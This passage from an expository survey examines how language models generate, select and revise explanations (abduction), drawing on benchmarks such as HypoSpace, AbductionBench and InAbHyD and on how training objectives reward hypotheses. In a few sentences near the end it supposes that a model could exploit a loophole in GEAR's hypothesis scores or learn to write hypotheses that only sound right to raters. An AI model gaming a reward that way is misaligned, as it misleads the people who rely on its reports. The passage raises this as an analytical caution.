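Averaging this over a set of problems gives the expected coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled hypotheses is correct. The average depends heavily on how *p* varies between problems. Compare a set in which every problem has *p* = 0.01 with one in which half the problems have *p* = 0.02 and the other half have *p* = 0:

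| Samples per problem | Coverage if every *p* = 0.01 | Coverage if half have *p* = 0.02 and half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.0% |

Coverage looks the same for the two sets with one sample and almost the same with ten. In the second set, it can never pass 50%, because more sampling can't produce a hypothesis that the model has no chance of writing. A thousand samples will also almost certainly miss a hypothesis that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each sample.

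Real problems also vary widely in difficulty. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that an older model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the software faults in a standard test with one sample each and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard, 27 samples each would have been enough to fix 99% of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slow improvement. The chance of failing to solve any single problem shrinks exponentially with more samples, but the hardest problems account for a growing share of the average failure rate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the rate of improvement. If *p* is the chance that one sample solves a problem, and the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* to the power α−1, then the share of problems still unsolved after *k* samples eventually falls in proportion to *k* to the power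 −α. With α = 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

Coverage also assumes that someone can recognize the right hypothesis among the samples. A program can test software fixes, but no such program exists for most explanations. Choosing a hypothesis is also a different task from generating one, and *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reports different scores for the two tasks even on the same material.

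### Finding every explanation that fits

Three explanations fitted the technician's readings, and a model that named one of them might never have produced the others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured how much of the full set models find. They used three kinds of puzzle for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits:

- In the causal puzzles, the model sees which parts of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs one part. It proposes a set of arrows between the parts that would produce those responses.
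- In the block puzzles, the model sees which squares of a grid look occupied from above and proposes stacks of blocks, with none floating. Three occupied squares and a height limit of three allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.
- In the genetic puzzles, the model sees which combinations of parents pass on a trait. It proposes a formula built from operators such as AND, OR and NOT.

Each model usually made as many proposals as there were hypotheses that fit the observations. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found. If 27 arrangements fit a puzzle's observations and a model makes 27 valid proposals, seven of which are repeats, its validity is 100% but its recovery is only 74%.

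The table gives average recovery on the hardest of the original puzzles and on two larger ones, which Chen and colleagues tried only with the three strongest models.

| Model | Causal, 6 parts | Blocks, 27 arrangements | Genetic, hardest | Causal, 160 graphs | Blocks, 125 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
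| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 57.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% | – | – |

On the two larger puzzles, every explanation the three models generated was valid, so their entire shortfall came from repetition. They would have received full marks on a test that required only one valid explanation.

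Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a short calculation. If *K* hypotheses together receive a share α of a model's probability, *N* independent samples will on average find at most *K* + *N*(1−α) different hypotheses. When 20 hypotheses receive 99% of the probability, 160 samples find at most 21.6 of the 160 graphs on average, and tripling the samples raises that limit only to 24.8. The calculation is a rough guide, because in their task definitions each proposal also depends on the earlier ones, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Tripling the samples on the hardest genetic puzzles changed recovery by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the temperature didn't help consistently either.

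The models also tended to produce simple hypotheses. On the hardest genetic puzzles, GPT-5 found 68% of the formulas with up to three operators, but no model found any with four or five. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each exact length, four of the seven models found a few long ones, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery rate fell from 25.6% to 6.4%.

Missing the long formulas may not matter much. In one genetic puzzle with a single observation, 40 formulas fitted, and GPT-4o listed nine before stopping as if the list were complete. But two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different rules, and one observation rules out half of them, so the 40 formulas make at most eight different sets of predictions. Chen and colleagues merged formulas that differed trivially, such as "A and B" and "B and A", but not every logically equivalent pair. A scientist who already had a simple rule would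 lose nothing by skipping a longer version of it. The block puzzles are stronger evidence, because different arrangements of blocks are different states of the world.

On real data from six yeast genes, four of the models recovered 86% to 100% of the hypotheses that fit, and the other three recovered none. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well solve larger puzzles. HypoSpace supplies the components of every hypothesis, so it measures how thoroughly a model searches a known space and can't show whether the model would propose a new kind of cause.

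### What scientists thought of the hypotheses

Nobody can list every hypothesis that fits an open scientific question, so researchers usually ask experts to judge the hypotheses that models generate. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They used a language model to extract the central puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then removed anything that revealed the authors' hypotheses and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each participating author rated five of the resulting hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

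To measure variety, Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The 19 models without a reasoning stage produced tightly clustered hypotheses. The seven reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out, and their spread didn't differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. In a further sample of journal articles published in 2026, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training, the reasoning models' spread was about 29% wider than the other models'. Parameter counts alone didn't account for the difference. These results suggest that models can produce more varied hypotheses by working through a problem first, although reasoning models differ in how developers trained them too. Distance between texts is also a crude measure of variety, because two hypotheses can describe the same mechanism in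 different words.

The models seldom proposed that an expected effect would be absent. For example, one group of social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility to the other party, while GPT-4o and o3 both predicted effects. Authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in under 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the 26 models did. A likely reason is that scientists publish few such findings, so few appear in the models' training data. Training on human preferences is a less convincing explanation, because the preference-trained version predicted no effect less often in two of three pairs of models but slightly more often in the third.

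Automated judges were poor substitutes for the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges gave almost everything a fairly good score and rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, based on Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score *r*. They trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a scientist preferring hypothesis A to hypothesis B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the probability is 73%. On new pairs in biology, the model picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The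 best existing reward model was right between 49% and 55% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For comparison, reviewers for academic conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The reward model scored higher, but it was predicting one person's preferences among short hypotheses, while the 61% measures agreement between different people judging whole papers. The reward model's result shows that scientists' taste is partly predictable.

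Predicting which hypotheses people will favor doesn't show which ones are true. Nobody tested the hypotheses, and the participants knew they came from AI. Participants were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought probable, and they gave higher probabilities to those that resembled their own. A correct hypothesis that contradicted a field's assumptions could therefore score badly.

Ratings of an idea can also change once someone carries it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Beforehand, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After seeing the results, they rated the human ideas higher, at 4.78 against 4.13, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*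 (2026) reproduces these figures. The ideas were for projects, not explanations of observations, but the same caution applies to any rating of an untested hypothesis. A model trained to get high ratings might get better at writing hypotheses that sound right.

### Whether this is abduction or imitation

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models don't perform abduction and only reproduce the form of human explanations. Pretraining text contains many examples of people listing possible causes and then picking one, so a model that predicts text well will do the same. In the car example, the model ends by choosing the battery "based on your description", although the user has described only a cold morning. On this view, the model samples plausible candidates without checking them against the world or understanding what would make one true. It also tends to give an explanation when a follow-up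 question is needed, which Floridi and colleagues call "over-abduction". They made up these exchanges to illustrate their view, so the exchanges don't test it.

Some of the evidence is what one would expect from a system that leans on common patterns in text, including the repeated favorites, the shortage of null hypotheses and the clustered ideas. GPT-4's failure to choose "neither" in Abe and colleagues' syllogism test also looks like over-abduction, though Llama-3-70B did much better when given a few examples.

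The HypoSpace results are harder to explain as pure imitation of how explanations usually sound. On the six-part causal puzzles, GPT-5 found 99.2% of the valid graphs and proposed no invalid ones. A single misplaced arrow can make a graph invalid, so the model must have been tracking the constraints in some way.

Floridi and colleagues have two replies to successes of this kind. The first is that a reasoning model still only predicts tokens, including the tokens in its written reasoning. That is true, but it leaves open what the network computes to predict them. The second is that the model may have seen many similar problems in training. This could well explain some results, but it could be used to dismiss any result unless someone specifies in advance how similar a training example must be to count.

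Part of the disagreement is about what "abduction" means. Floridi and colleagues accept that models seem to manage "weak abduction", meaning that they produce plausible hypotheses, some of which a human investigator may not have thought of. If abduction also requires experience of the world, a text-only model by definition cannot perform it, whatever its test scores.

Experiments can test their claim that performance may break down on truly novel problems. HypoSpace tests it only partly, because its puzzles require new combinations of arrows, blocks and operators that the model already has.

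## How models choose between explanations and revise them

A model with several candidate explanations has to choose one. A careful reasoner works out what each candidate predicts, compares the predictions with the evidence, weighs those that fit by their explanatory virtues, and then looks for new evidence that would distinguish between any that remain. Language models may skip steps or mix them up, and each step can fail in a different way.

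### The four steps and how they fail

AbductionBench, a collection of tests by Salimi and colleagues, includes a puzzle about a murder in a department store. A salesman sees a customer, Louis Murphy, alive at 10:36 and finds him dead in the fitting room at 11:10. Each of the four hypotheses names a different suspect and predicts that this suspect was in the fitting room between those times. Ed Puckett had left the fitting room by 10:25. Gene Roberts never tried anything on, and George Whitley came over from the shoe department, placed an order at the cash register and left. Justin Tanner took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04, so he is the only suspect who fits the prediction.

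GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's models, wrote that Justin was "a likely suspect". It also raised the possibility that someone had impersonated Louis, and proposed checking security footage it could not see. It then gave Ed Puckett as its answer. The model had identified the important times but never used them to rule anyone out, so it failed at comparing predictions with evidence.

Deriving predictions fails earlier, when a hypothesis is too vague to predict anything. "Something is wrong with the electronics" would fit almost any set of readings in the storeroom, so no reading could count against it. Weighing virtues fails when a virtue such as simplicity favors a false explanation, or when the true explanation isn't on the list and the winner is only the best of the false ones.

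The search for new evidence fails when the reasoner picks a test for which the surviving hypotheses predict the same result. A result favors one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. In the storeroom, the normal handheld reading was 49 times as probable under the power fault as under the stuck heater, which was enough to reverse their ranking. For another reading from the wall, the ratio would have been close to 1.

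Salimi and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the reasoning that models wrote before answering. In three of the larger models, reasoning that led to a correct answer used 72% of the observations on average, compared with 61% for reasoning that led to a wrong one. Across all eight models, reasoning that led to a wrong answer also had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps. In one attempt at a puzzle about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna immediately concluded that a note tucked into chapter 16 pointed to a suspect who cared about that chapter, and then treated the later clues as further proof. In another attempt, it first considered who had controlled the book's hiding place and named the right culprit.

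A model's written reasoning only roughly reflects what it computes. For example, Gemini-3.8-Flash solved a different murder puzzle even though the last step it wrote discussed only the innocent suspect.

### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

AbductionBench combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medical diagnosis, detective stories, computer faults and formal logic. Salimi and colleagues drew 50 problems from each and gave them to eight models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families. In 21 datasets the model receives all the evidence at the start, which they call static delivery. In one dataset the evidence arrives in a fixed order (passive delivery), and in the other five the model decides what to ask or test next (interactive delivery).

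Two of the static datasets, ART and e-CARE, test both choosing an explanation and generating one. ART consists of very short stories. In one problem, the narrator's wife had a public holiday off work, and the couple then spent a relaxing evening on the couch. In the choosing version, the model decides whether they more plausibly went cycling at a lake or had no time to do anything. In the generating version, it writes the missing event itself. The average score across models and prompts was 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for generating. On e-CARE, a set of questions about everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

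These drops probably overstate the difference. Both choosing tasks have two options, so guessing scores 50% on average. If a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. On that assumption, a model that scores 84.5% on ART knows 69% of the answers, and one that scores 82.8% on e-CARE knows about 66%. The gap then shrinks from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE.

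The scores for generated answers also depend on the marking, because a judge model compared each answer with a single reference explanation. If the reference explains an evening on the couch by a bicycle ride, a strict judge would mark a morning of gardening wrong, even though it explains the evening equally well. In addition, the generation task in e-CARE's original form is to explain why a given cause has a given effect, which is different from judging which of two causes is more plausible. Proposing an explanation is very likely harder than recognizing one, but these scores don't show how much harder.

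Accuracy also fell for every model, by 10.6 points on average, when the models could select more than one option. A model that must pick a single option only has to find the strongest one, but when several may be right, it has to decide whether each is good enough. This is closer to what Lipton thought inference to the best explanation requires.

Short problems of this kind may need little explicit reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88% on e-CARE, close to the best language models. On long detective stories it scored 36%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model. A high score on two-sentence stories is therefore poor evidence that a system can weigh many clues.

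### Revising an explanation as evidence arrives

In the passive dataset, AthenaBench, the model has to name the hacking group behind a cyberattack, using 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's profile, techniques and past incidents. The evidence arrives over four to six turns, and the model gives an answer after each turn. Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes.

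In 314 of the 400 episodes (78.5%), the model named the same group at every turn. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. Most of these unchanged answers were wrong. Only 79 of the 400 final answers were right, and in seven of those cases the first answer had been wrong. That leaves at most 72 right answers among the 314, so the model repeated a wrong answer to the end in at least 242 episodes. In two other episodes, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Revising more often didn't help by itself, since the smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never found the right group.

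Causes other than anchoring could also explain why models fail to revise their guesses. The groups' profiles usually came first, so the later evidence may have added little. A model that has no information about an obscure hacking group also can't switch to it, however much evidence it gets. Showing all the evidence at once to a model that hadn't yet guessed would help separate these causes. If it did no better than a model that had guessed along the way, then the earlier guesses weren't the cause.

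The interactive datasets test whether models can find useful evidence for themselves. Four involve simulated patients, and one involves faults in cloud computing. The judge model marked each question or test as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. The share marked relevant fell as the episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of the decline occurs because easy cases end early and only the hard ones reach the later turns.

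Only 35% of the episodes opened with a relevant question or test. Those episodes ended in a correct answer 39.7% of the time, and the others 16.6% of the time. A good first question may have led to the correct answer, but a model that starts with the right disease as a hypothesis will also produce better questions about it. Relevance is also judged in hindsight, so a judge who knows the diagnosis may call a question irrelevant even though it can be sensible to ask about a likely disease that the patient turns out not to have.

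AbductionBench has other limits. With 50 cases, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the models attempted each passive or interactive case only once. Salimi and colleagues looked over samples of the judge model's decisions but didn't measure its accuracy systematically. None of the eight models was a company's flagship. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning in the passive and interactive tasks, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where they could only set it to a minimum.

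Turning off reasoning may greatly affect the results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models violate Bayes' theorem when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models calculate exact posteriors when the problem determines them, and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. The hackers' cases are harder in one respect, because the model isn't given the probabilities and has to judge how strongly a technique points to one group. Still, the 78.5% doesn't show how well the best current models perform.

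Similar problems appear in research agents, language models that plan and carry out investigations using software tools. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs in eight fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs, and in 26% they revised a belief because something had refuted it. A run in which nothing contradicts the hypothesis needs no revision, so the 26% isn't a success rate. The agents in *Into the Unknown* (2026), which worked on open research problems, sometimes accepted results despite contradictory evidence, even though they could retry up to five times.

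An agent's setup seems to affect whether it records and revises its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent given only a plan moved from hypotheses to tests and on to more hypotheses, without ever writing down a belief and updating it. An agent given a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence went through the whole cycle of hypothesis, test and update. This shows that an agent can keep such records, but not that the resulting beliefs are more accurate.

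### Noticing a change and explaining it

A reasoner can also notice that something is wrong without being able to say what. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test that measures noticing a change separately from identifying it. A model gets a small formal system and a second version that may contain altered rules. It probes the second version's behavior, decides whether anything has changed, and then identifies any changes using a fixed set of types. One of the systems is the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that computes only by applying functions to inputs.

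An invented example in ordinary arithmetic shows why the second task is harder. A function adds its input *x* to itself, so applying it to 3 should give 3 + 3, but the altered system returns 3 + *x*. This one output is enough to show that a rule has changed. But the system might be replacing only the first *x*, or every *x* except the last, and both faults give 3 + *x* here. To tell them apart, the model has to try a function with three occurrences, *x* + *x* + *x*, where the first fault gives 3 + *x* + *x* and the second gives 3 + 3 + *x*.

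Steiglechner and colleagues found this pattern in both mid-range and leading models, which often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. The models did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. A change that accounts for most of the odd outputs looks like a complete explanation until someone checks the rest. Giving the models more room to reason helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues treat that result as preliminary.

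Elenchos avoids two of AbductionBench's problems. A program can mark the answers exactly, and a model can't succeed by remembering which hacking group uses which technique. But the task supplies the possible types of change, so Elenchos tests a difficult kind of selection and doesn't test whether a model can invent new kinds of cause.

### Turning explanatory virtues into scores

When several hypotheses survive the evidence, a reasoner can rank them by virtues such as simplicity and coherence. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to turn these virtues into numbers. Their method, IBE-Eval, works on questions with two possible causes or effects. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a chain of if-then statements, and software scores each chain on four criteria:

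- Consistency: a program checks whether the chain logically connects the premise to the conclusion.
- Parsimony: the score counts the steps in the proof and the nouns in the explanation that the question didn't contain. Lower is better.
- Coherence: a second model rates how strongly each "if" supports its "then", and the software averages the ratings.
- Uncertainty: a third model rates how much the explanation hedges with words such as "probably".

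The method combines the scores using a linear formula fitted on a small set of examples, then chooses the explanation with the higher total. The table gives accuracy on explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for e-CARE and COPA, another set of everyday causal questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for the choice | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 54% |
| Number of proof steps | 67% | 66% |
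| Number of new nouns | 67% | 66% |
| Coherence | 66% | 56% |
| Hedging | 70% | 59% |
| All criteria together | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59% | 43% |
| People | 95% | 90% |

Consistency was nearly useless for choosing between explanations because the models could build a valid argument for either option. The models added premises to reach a wrong answer, so those explanations averaged about 6% more steps and 10% more new nouns than explanations for the right one. Dalal and colleagues point out that IBE-Eval doesn't check facts, so a consistent explanation can still be false.

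Hedging was the most useful criterion on COPA, although it isn't an explanatory virtue. GPT-3.5 hedged more when defending the weaker option, so the score probably reflected the model's uncertainty. Training a model to sound confident could remove the hedging from its bad explanations without improving them, which would make the criterion less useful.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and current models are much better judges of explanations, but they can still favor one for the wrong reasons. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models explained judgments about social bias, and each preferred the explanations it had written. If the same preference holds elsewhere, a model that ranks its own hypotheses will partly be ranking them by how well they match its own style.

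### Whether models prefer simple hypotheses

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) measured simplicity more strictly. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. In the paper's test, called InAbHyD, a program builds a tree of invented categories, hides some of the facts about them, and lists observations that the hidden facts would explain. The invented names stop a model from relying on what it learned in training about real animals or people.

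In one of the easier problems, every gergit is a dalpist, gergits are rainy, and dalpists are liquid and brown. The full problem also contains irrelevant facts. The observations are that Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. The hidden fact is that Pamela is a gergit, which explains all three observations, since a gergit is also a dalpist.

Many other answers would explain the observations too. Sun and Saparov therefore count how often each proposed hypothesis serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. The quality of an answer is

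average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per hidden fact,

or 0 if the answer leaves any observation unexplained. For Pamela, the formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Uses of each hypothesis | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela is a gergit | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pamela is a dalpist, and Pamela is rainy | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pamela is rainy, Pamela is liquid, and Pamela is brown | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

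All three answers are "weakly" correct because they account for every observation. Only the first is what Sun and Saparov call strongly correct, because it matches the hidden fact. The last just repeats the observations.

On trees with one level and a single hidden fact, models were more than 80% accurate by either standard. They did much worse when a problem had several hidden facts. Adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model in that comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Problems with four levels had about 47 stated facts and 20 observations. At least 20% of each model's answers to these problems still explained every observation, but very few were the simplest explanation available.

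The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. On shallow trees, their answers often explained nearly everything but matched the hidden facts less often. This gap remained at every depth, though newer models may have narrowed it.

The most common mistake was adding an unnecessary hypothesis. For example, one model's answer included both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy", although the model had already been given the fact that dropants are gompers. The second hypothesis follows from the first, so it made the answer longer without changing its predictions.

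A high score may also come from a fixed bias instead of a judgment about simplicity. *Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias?*, a blog post about a test adapted from InAbHyD, reports that models tended to generalize by a fixed amount whatever the structure of the problem. For most models, accuracy on problems that needed one step up the tree and accuracy on those that needed two added up to roughly 100%. This would happen if a model often went up the same number of steps for both kinds of problem, and so got one kind right and the other wrong.

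### Why the simpler explanation may be false

The program behind InAbHyD makes the simplest answer the true one. Sun and Saparov found that their quality score matched people's choices 79% of the time. But they had asked people for the most concise hypothesis that explained the observations well, so the agreement shows that the score tracks concision. In their mathematical argument for the score, they also assume that theories with fewer axioms are more probable.

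That assumption often fails when the simpler theory is also the more general one. "All rodents are mammals" is simpler than "all rats are mammals, and all squirrels are mammals", and it explains the same observations about rats and squirrels. But if the general claim is true, both narrow claims are true, so it can't be more probable than the two together. Scientists still have good reasons to prefer investigating the general claim, as Peirce recommended, because it covers more cases and is easier to test, but neither advantage is a reason to believe it.

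Scores based on length also have the problem that an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. *Co-Linguistics* (2026), a proposal for using AI to build theories of language, suggests measuring a theory's parsimony by its length when written as computer code, but treats this as a first approximation and leaves the final judgment to scientists.

Choosing the explanation with the fewest causes can also mislead. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would produce both, while two conditions that each affect 1 person in 20 would produce one symptom each. If the two conditions are independent, 1 person in 400 has both, so the explanation with two causes is 25 times as probable as the explanation with one. A model that has learned to prefer single causes would explain the storeroom correctly but misdiagnose the patient, unless it also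 considered how common each cause is.

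## What training rewards, and whether that teaches abduction

Models learn habits from training, such as preferring a single cause. No standard stage of training scores a model on whether it found the right explanation for good reasons. Pretraining scores how well the model predicts the next token, fine-tuning scores how closely it matches a reference answer, preference training scores whether a judge prefers its answer, and reinforcement learning scores whether its answer passes an automatic check. Any of these could teach abduction if finding good explanations were the easiest way to score well, but often there is an easier way.

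### Pretraining and the last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that predicting text can teach abduction. His example is a long detective novel. On the last page, the detective promises to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts this word well must have understood the clues. In much other text, hidden facts such as a patient's illness or a speaker's motives also affect which words people write, so a model that infers those facts should predict the words better.

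The penalty formula shows that this incentive is small. If the model gives each of six suspects a probability of one sixth, its penalty on the culprit's name is about 1.79. If it solves the crime and is 95% sure, the penalty falls to 0.05. But a novel of 100,000 tokens with an average penalty of 2 has a total penalty of 200,000, so solving the crime reduces the total by less than a thousandth of one percent. A small model has much more to gain from learning grammar and common facts. Once a model has mastered those, inferences of this kind make up a larger share of its possible improvement, which is a reason to expect larger pretraining runs to help.

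The usual reply is that surface cues may be enough to name the culprit. Mystery writers often pick a culprit who seems helpful and above suspicion. A model that has learned such conventions might give the right name a probability of one half, which cuts the penalty to 0.69. The model would then get more than 60% of the benefit of solving the crime without following any clues. For a famous novel, it may remember a plot summary. Training rewards all these routes equally, so Sutskever's argument shows that pretraining rewards abduction but leaves open how much abduction a model learns.

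The novel is also a favorable case. It has already introduced the suspects, so predicting the last page mostly tests hypothesis selection, and its author knew who did it. Pretraining rewards predicting the explanation the writer gave, whether or not it was right. A doctor who wrote about childbed fever before Semmelweis didn't know the cause, so a model predicting that doctor's next sentence would do better to guess "overcrowding" than "infection".

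### Inferring a fact that no document states

Researchers have tested directly whether next-token training can teach a model a fact that its training data implies but never states. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code. Afterwards a model could identify the place as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. Models trained on individual coin flips could also report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to find complicated patterns.

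This is good evidence that prediction can produce at least a simple kind of abduction. A model could memorize every distance separately, but the hypothesis "this place is Paris" lowers the penalty on all of them at once. However, the model had already learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to connect the code to that city.

A smaller experiment with GPT-4o had mixed results. The training data were 900 questions and answers describing three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which replies in German, and Axolotl, which favors words that begin with vowels. The model was then given a few replies in one chatbot's style and asked its name. After German replies it often answered "Pangolin", but after vowel-heavy replies it became less likely to answer "Axolotl". German replies are strong evidence because the other two chatbots would hardly ever produce them. Vowel-heavy replies are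 a subtler clue, since ordinary English also has many words that begin with vowels.

### Copying an explanation and finding one

According to Salimi and colleagues, most work on training models for abduction uses supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on observations paired with reference explanations and learns to reproduce the explanations. This typically gives strong results on problems similar to the training examples.

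The score is again −log *p*, now on the tokens of the reference. Suppose the reference for the hot storeroom is "the heater is stuck". One model might compare all three possible faults before settling on the heater, while another has only learned that "thermometers" and "high" usually go with "heater". If they give the reference the same probability, they get the same score. The reference doesn't mention the rejected explanations or the handheld thermometer that would test them. Training also discourages "the power supply is faulty" as it does a silly answer, although that fault fits the readings too.

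*Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports about 50 reasonable hypotheses per observation, even in a fairly small knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things. A model trained on only one reference hypothesis per observation gets no credit for producing the others.

Fine-tuning can also use a stronger model's full written reasoning, a method called distillation. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a language model for mathematics with a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled version solved more problems, whether it had one attempt at each or many. Copying the steps of a search can therefore extend what a model can find, but only if a teacher can already do the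 search, and no teacher has the reasoning that leads to an explanation nobody has found.

### Scoring sets of hypotheses without reference answers

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the answers its judges prefer, so its answers come to reflect the judges' tastes, such as people's liking for familiar explanations.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, tried to do without both judges and reference answers. They used puzzles in which a hypothesis is a short program that turns inputs into outputs. A model proposes one hypothesis after another, and software scores the set on three criteria:

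- Consistency is the share of hypotheses that reproduce every given observation.
- Generalizability is the share of a large pool of other inputs for which a hypothesis makes a prediction.
- Diversity is how much the consistent hypotheses disagree about that pool. One measure, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. Another, β, is the average over pairs of hypotheses of 1 − (predictions they share ÷ distinct predictions they make between them).

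Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A table that lists these three cases is consistent, but it predicts nothing else, so it scores badly on generalizability. "Always output 1" and "reverse the digits" are also consistent, and both cover every whole number. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the first rule predicts 1 each time, and the second predicts 2, 3 and 4. They disagree on all three inputs, so γ is 2 and β is 1, the highest possible values for two hypotheses.

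He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models, 35% of which were consistent with the observations. In most settings, the higher-scoring of two consistent hypotheses was more likely to fit hidden observations, although its advantage shrank as the number of hidden observations grew from one to four.

The scores have a loophole because none of them measures simplicity. The rule "output 1 for 1, 10 and 100, and 7 for everything else" is consistent with the observations, makes a prediction for every input, and disagrees with "always output 1" as thoroughly as digit reversal does. But it only lists the observations and adds an arbitrary output for all other inputs. A longer training run would give a model more chances to find this loophole.

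He and colleagues used the scores to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They paired hypotheses and ranked those in a usable format above unusable ones, consistent hypotheses above inconsistent ones, and, when both were consistent, the higher-scoring one above the other. The more successful version of the training gave the model extra practice on whichever kind of pair it was learning fastest.

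| Model | Usable format | Consistent hypotheses | Diversity (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% → 97.0% | 0.2% → 2.0% | 1.00 → 1.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.8% → 99.7% | 3.7% → 4.1% | 1.00 → 1.05 |
| NextCoder-7B | 86.3% → 99.1% | 1.3% → 3.0% | 1.08 → 1.15 |

Llama's consistency rose tenfold, but mostly because it learned to write programs that run. Among its usable answers, the consistent share rose from roughly 1.3% to 2.1%. Qwen already used the right format and improved very little. NextCoder's consistency about doubled even after allowing for format, which is the best sign in the table that training improved the hypotheses themselves. On new problems with three guesses each, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 6.5%. So a model can learn something from scores of this kind without reference answers, but these models started out very weak.

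### Rewards for reconstructing the observations

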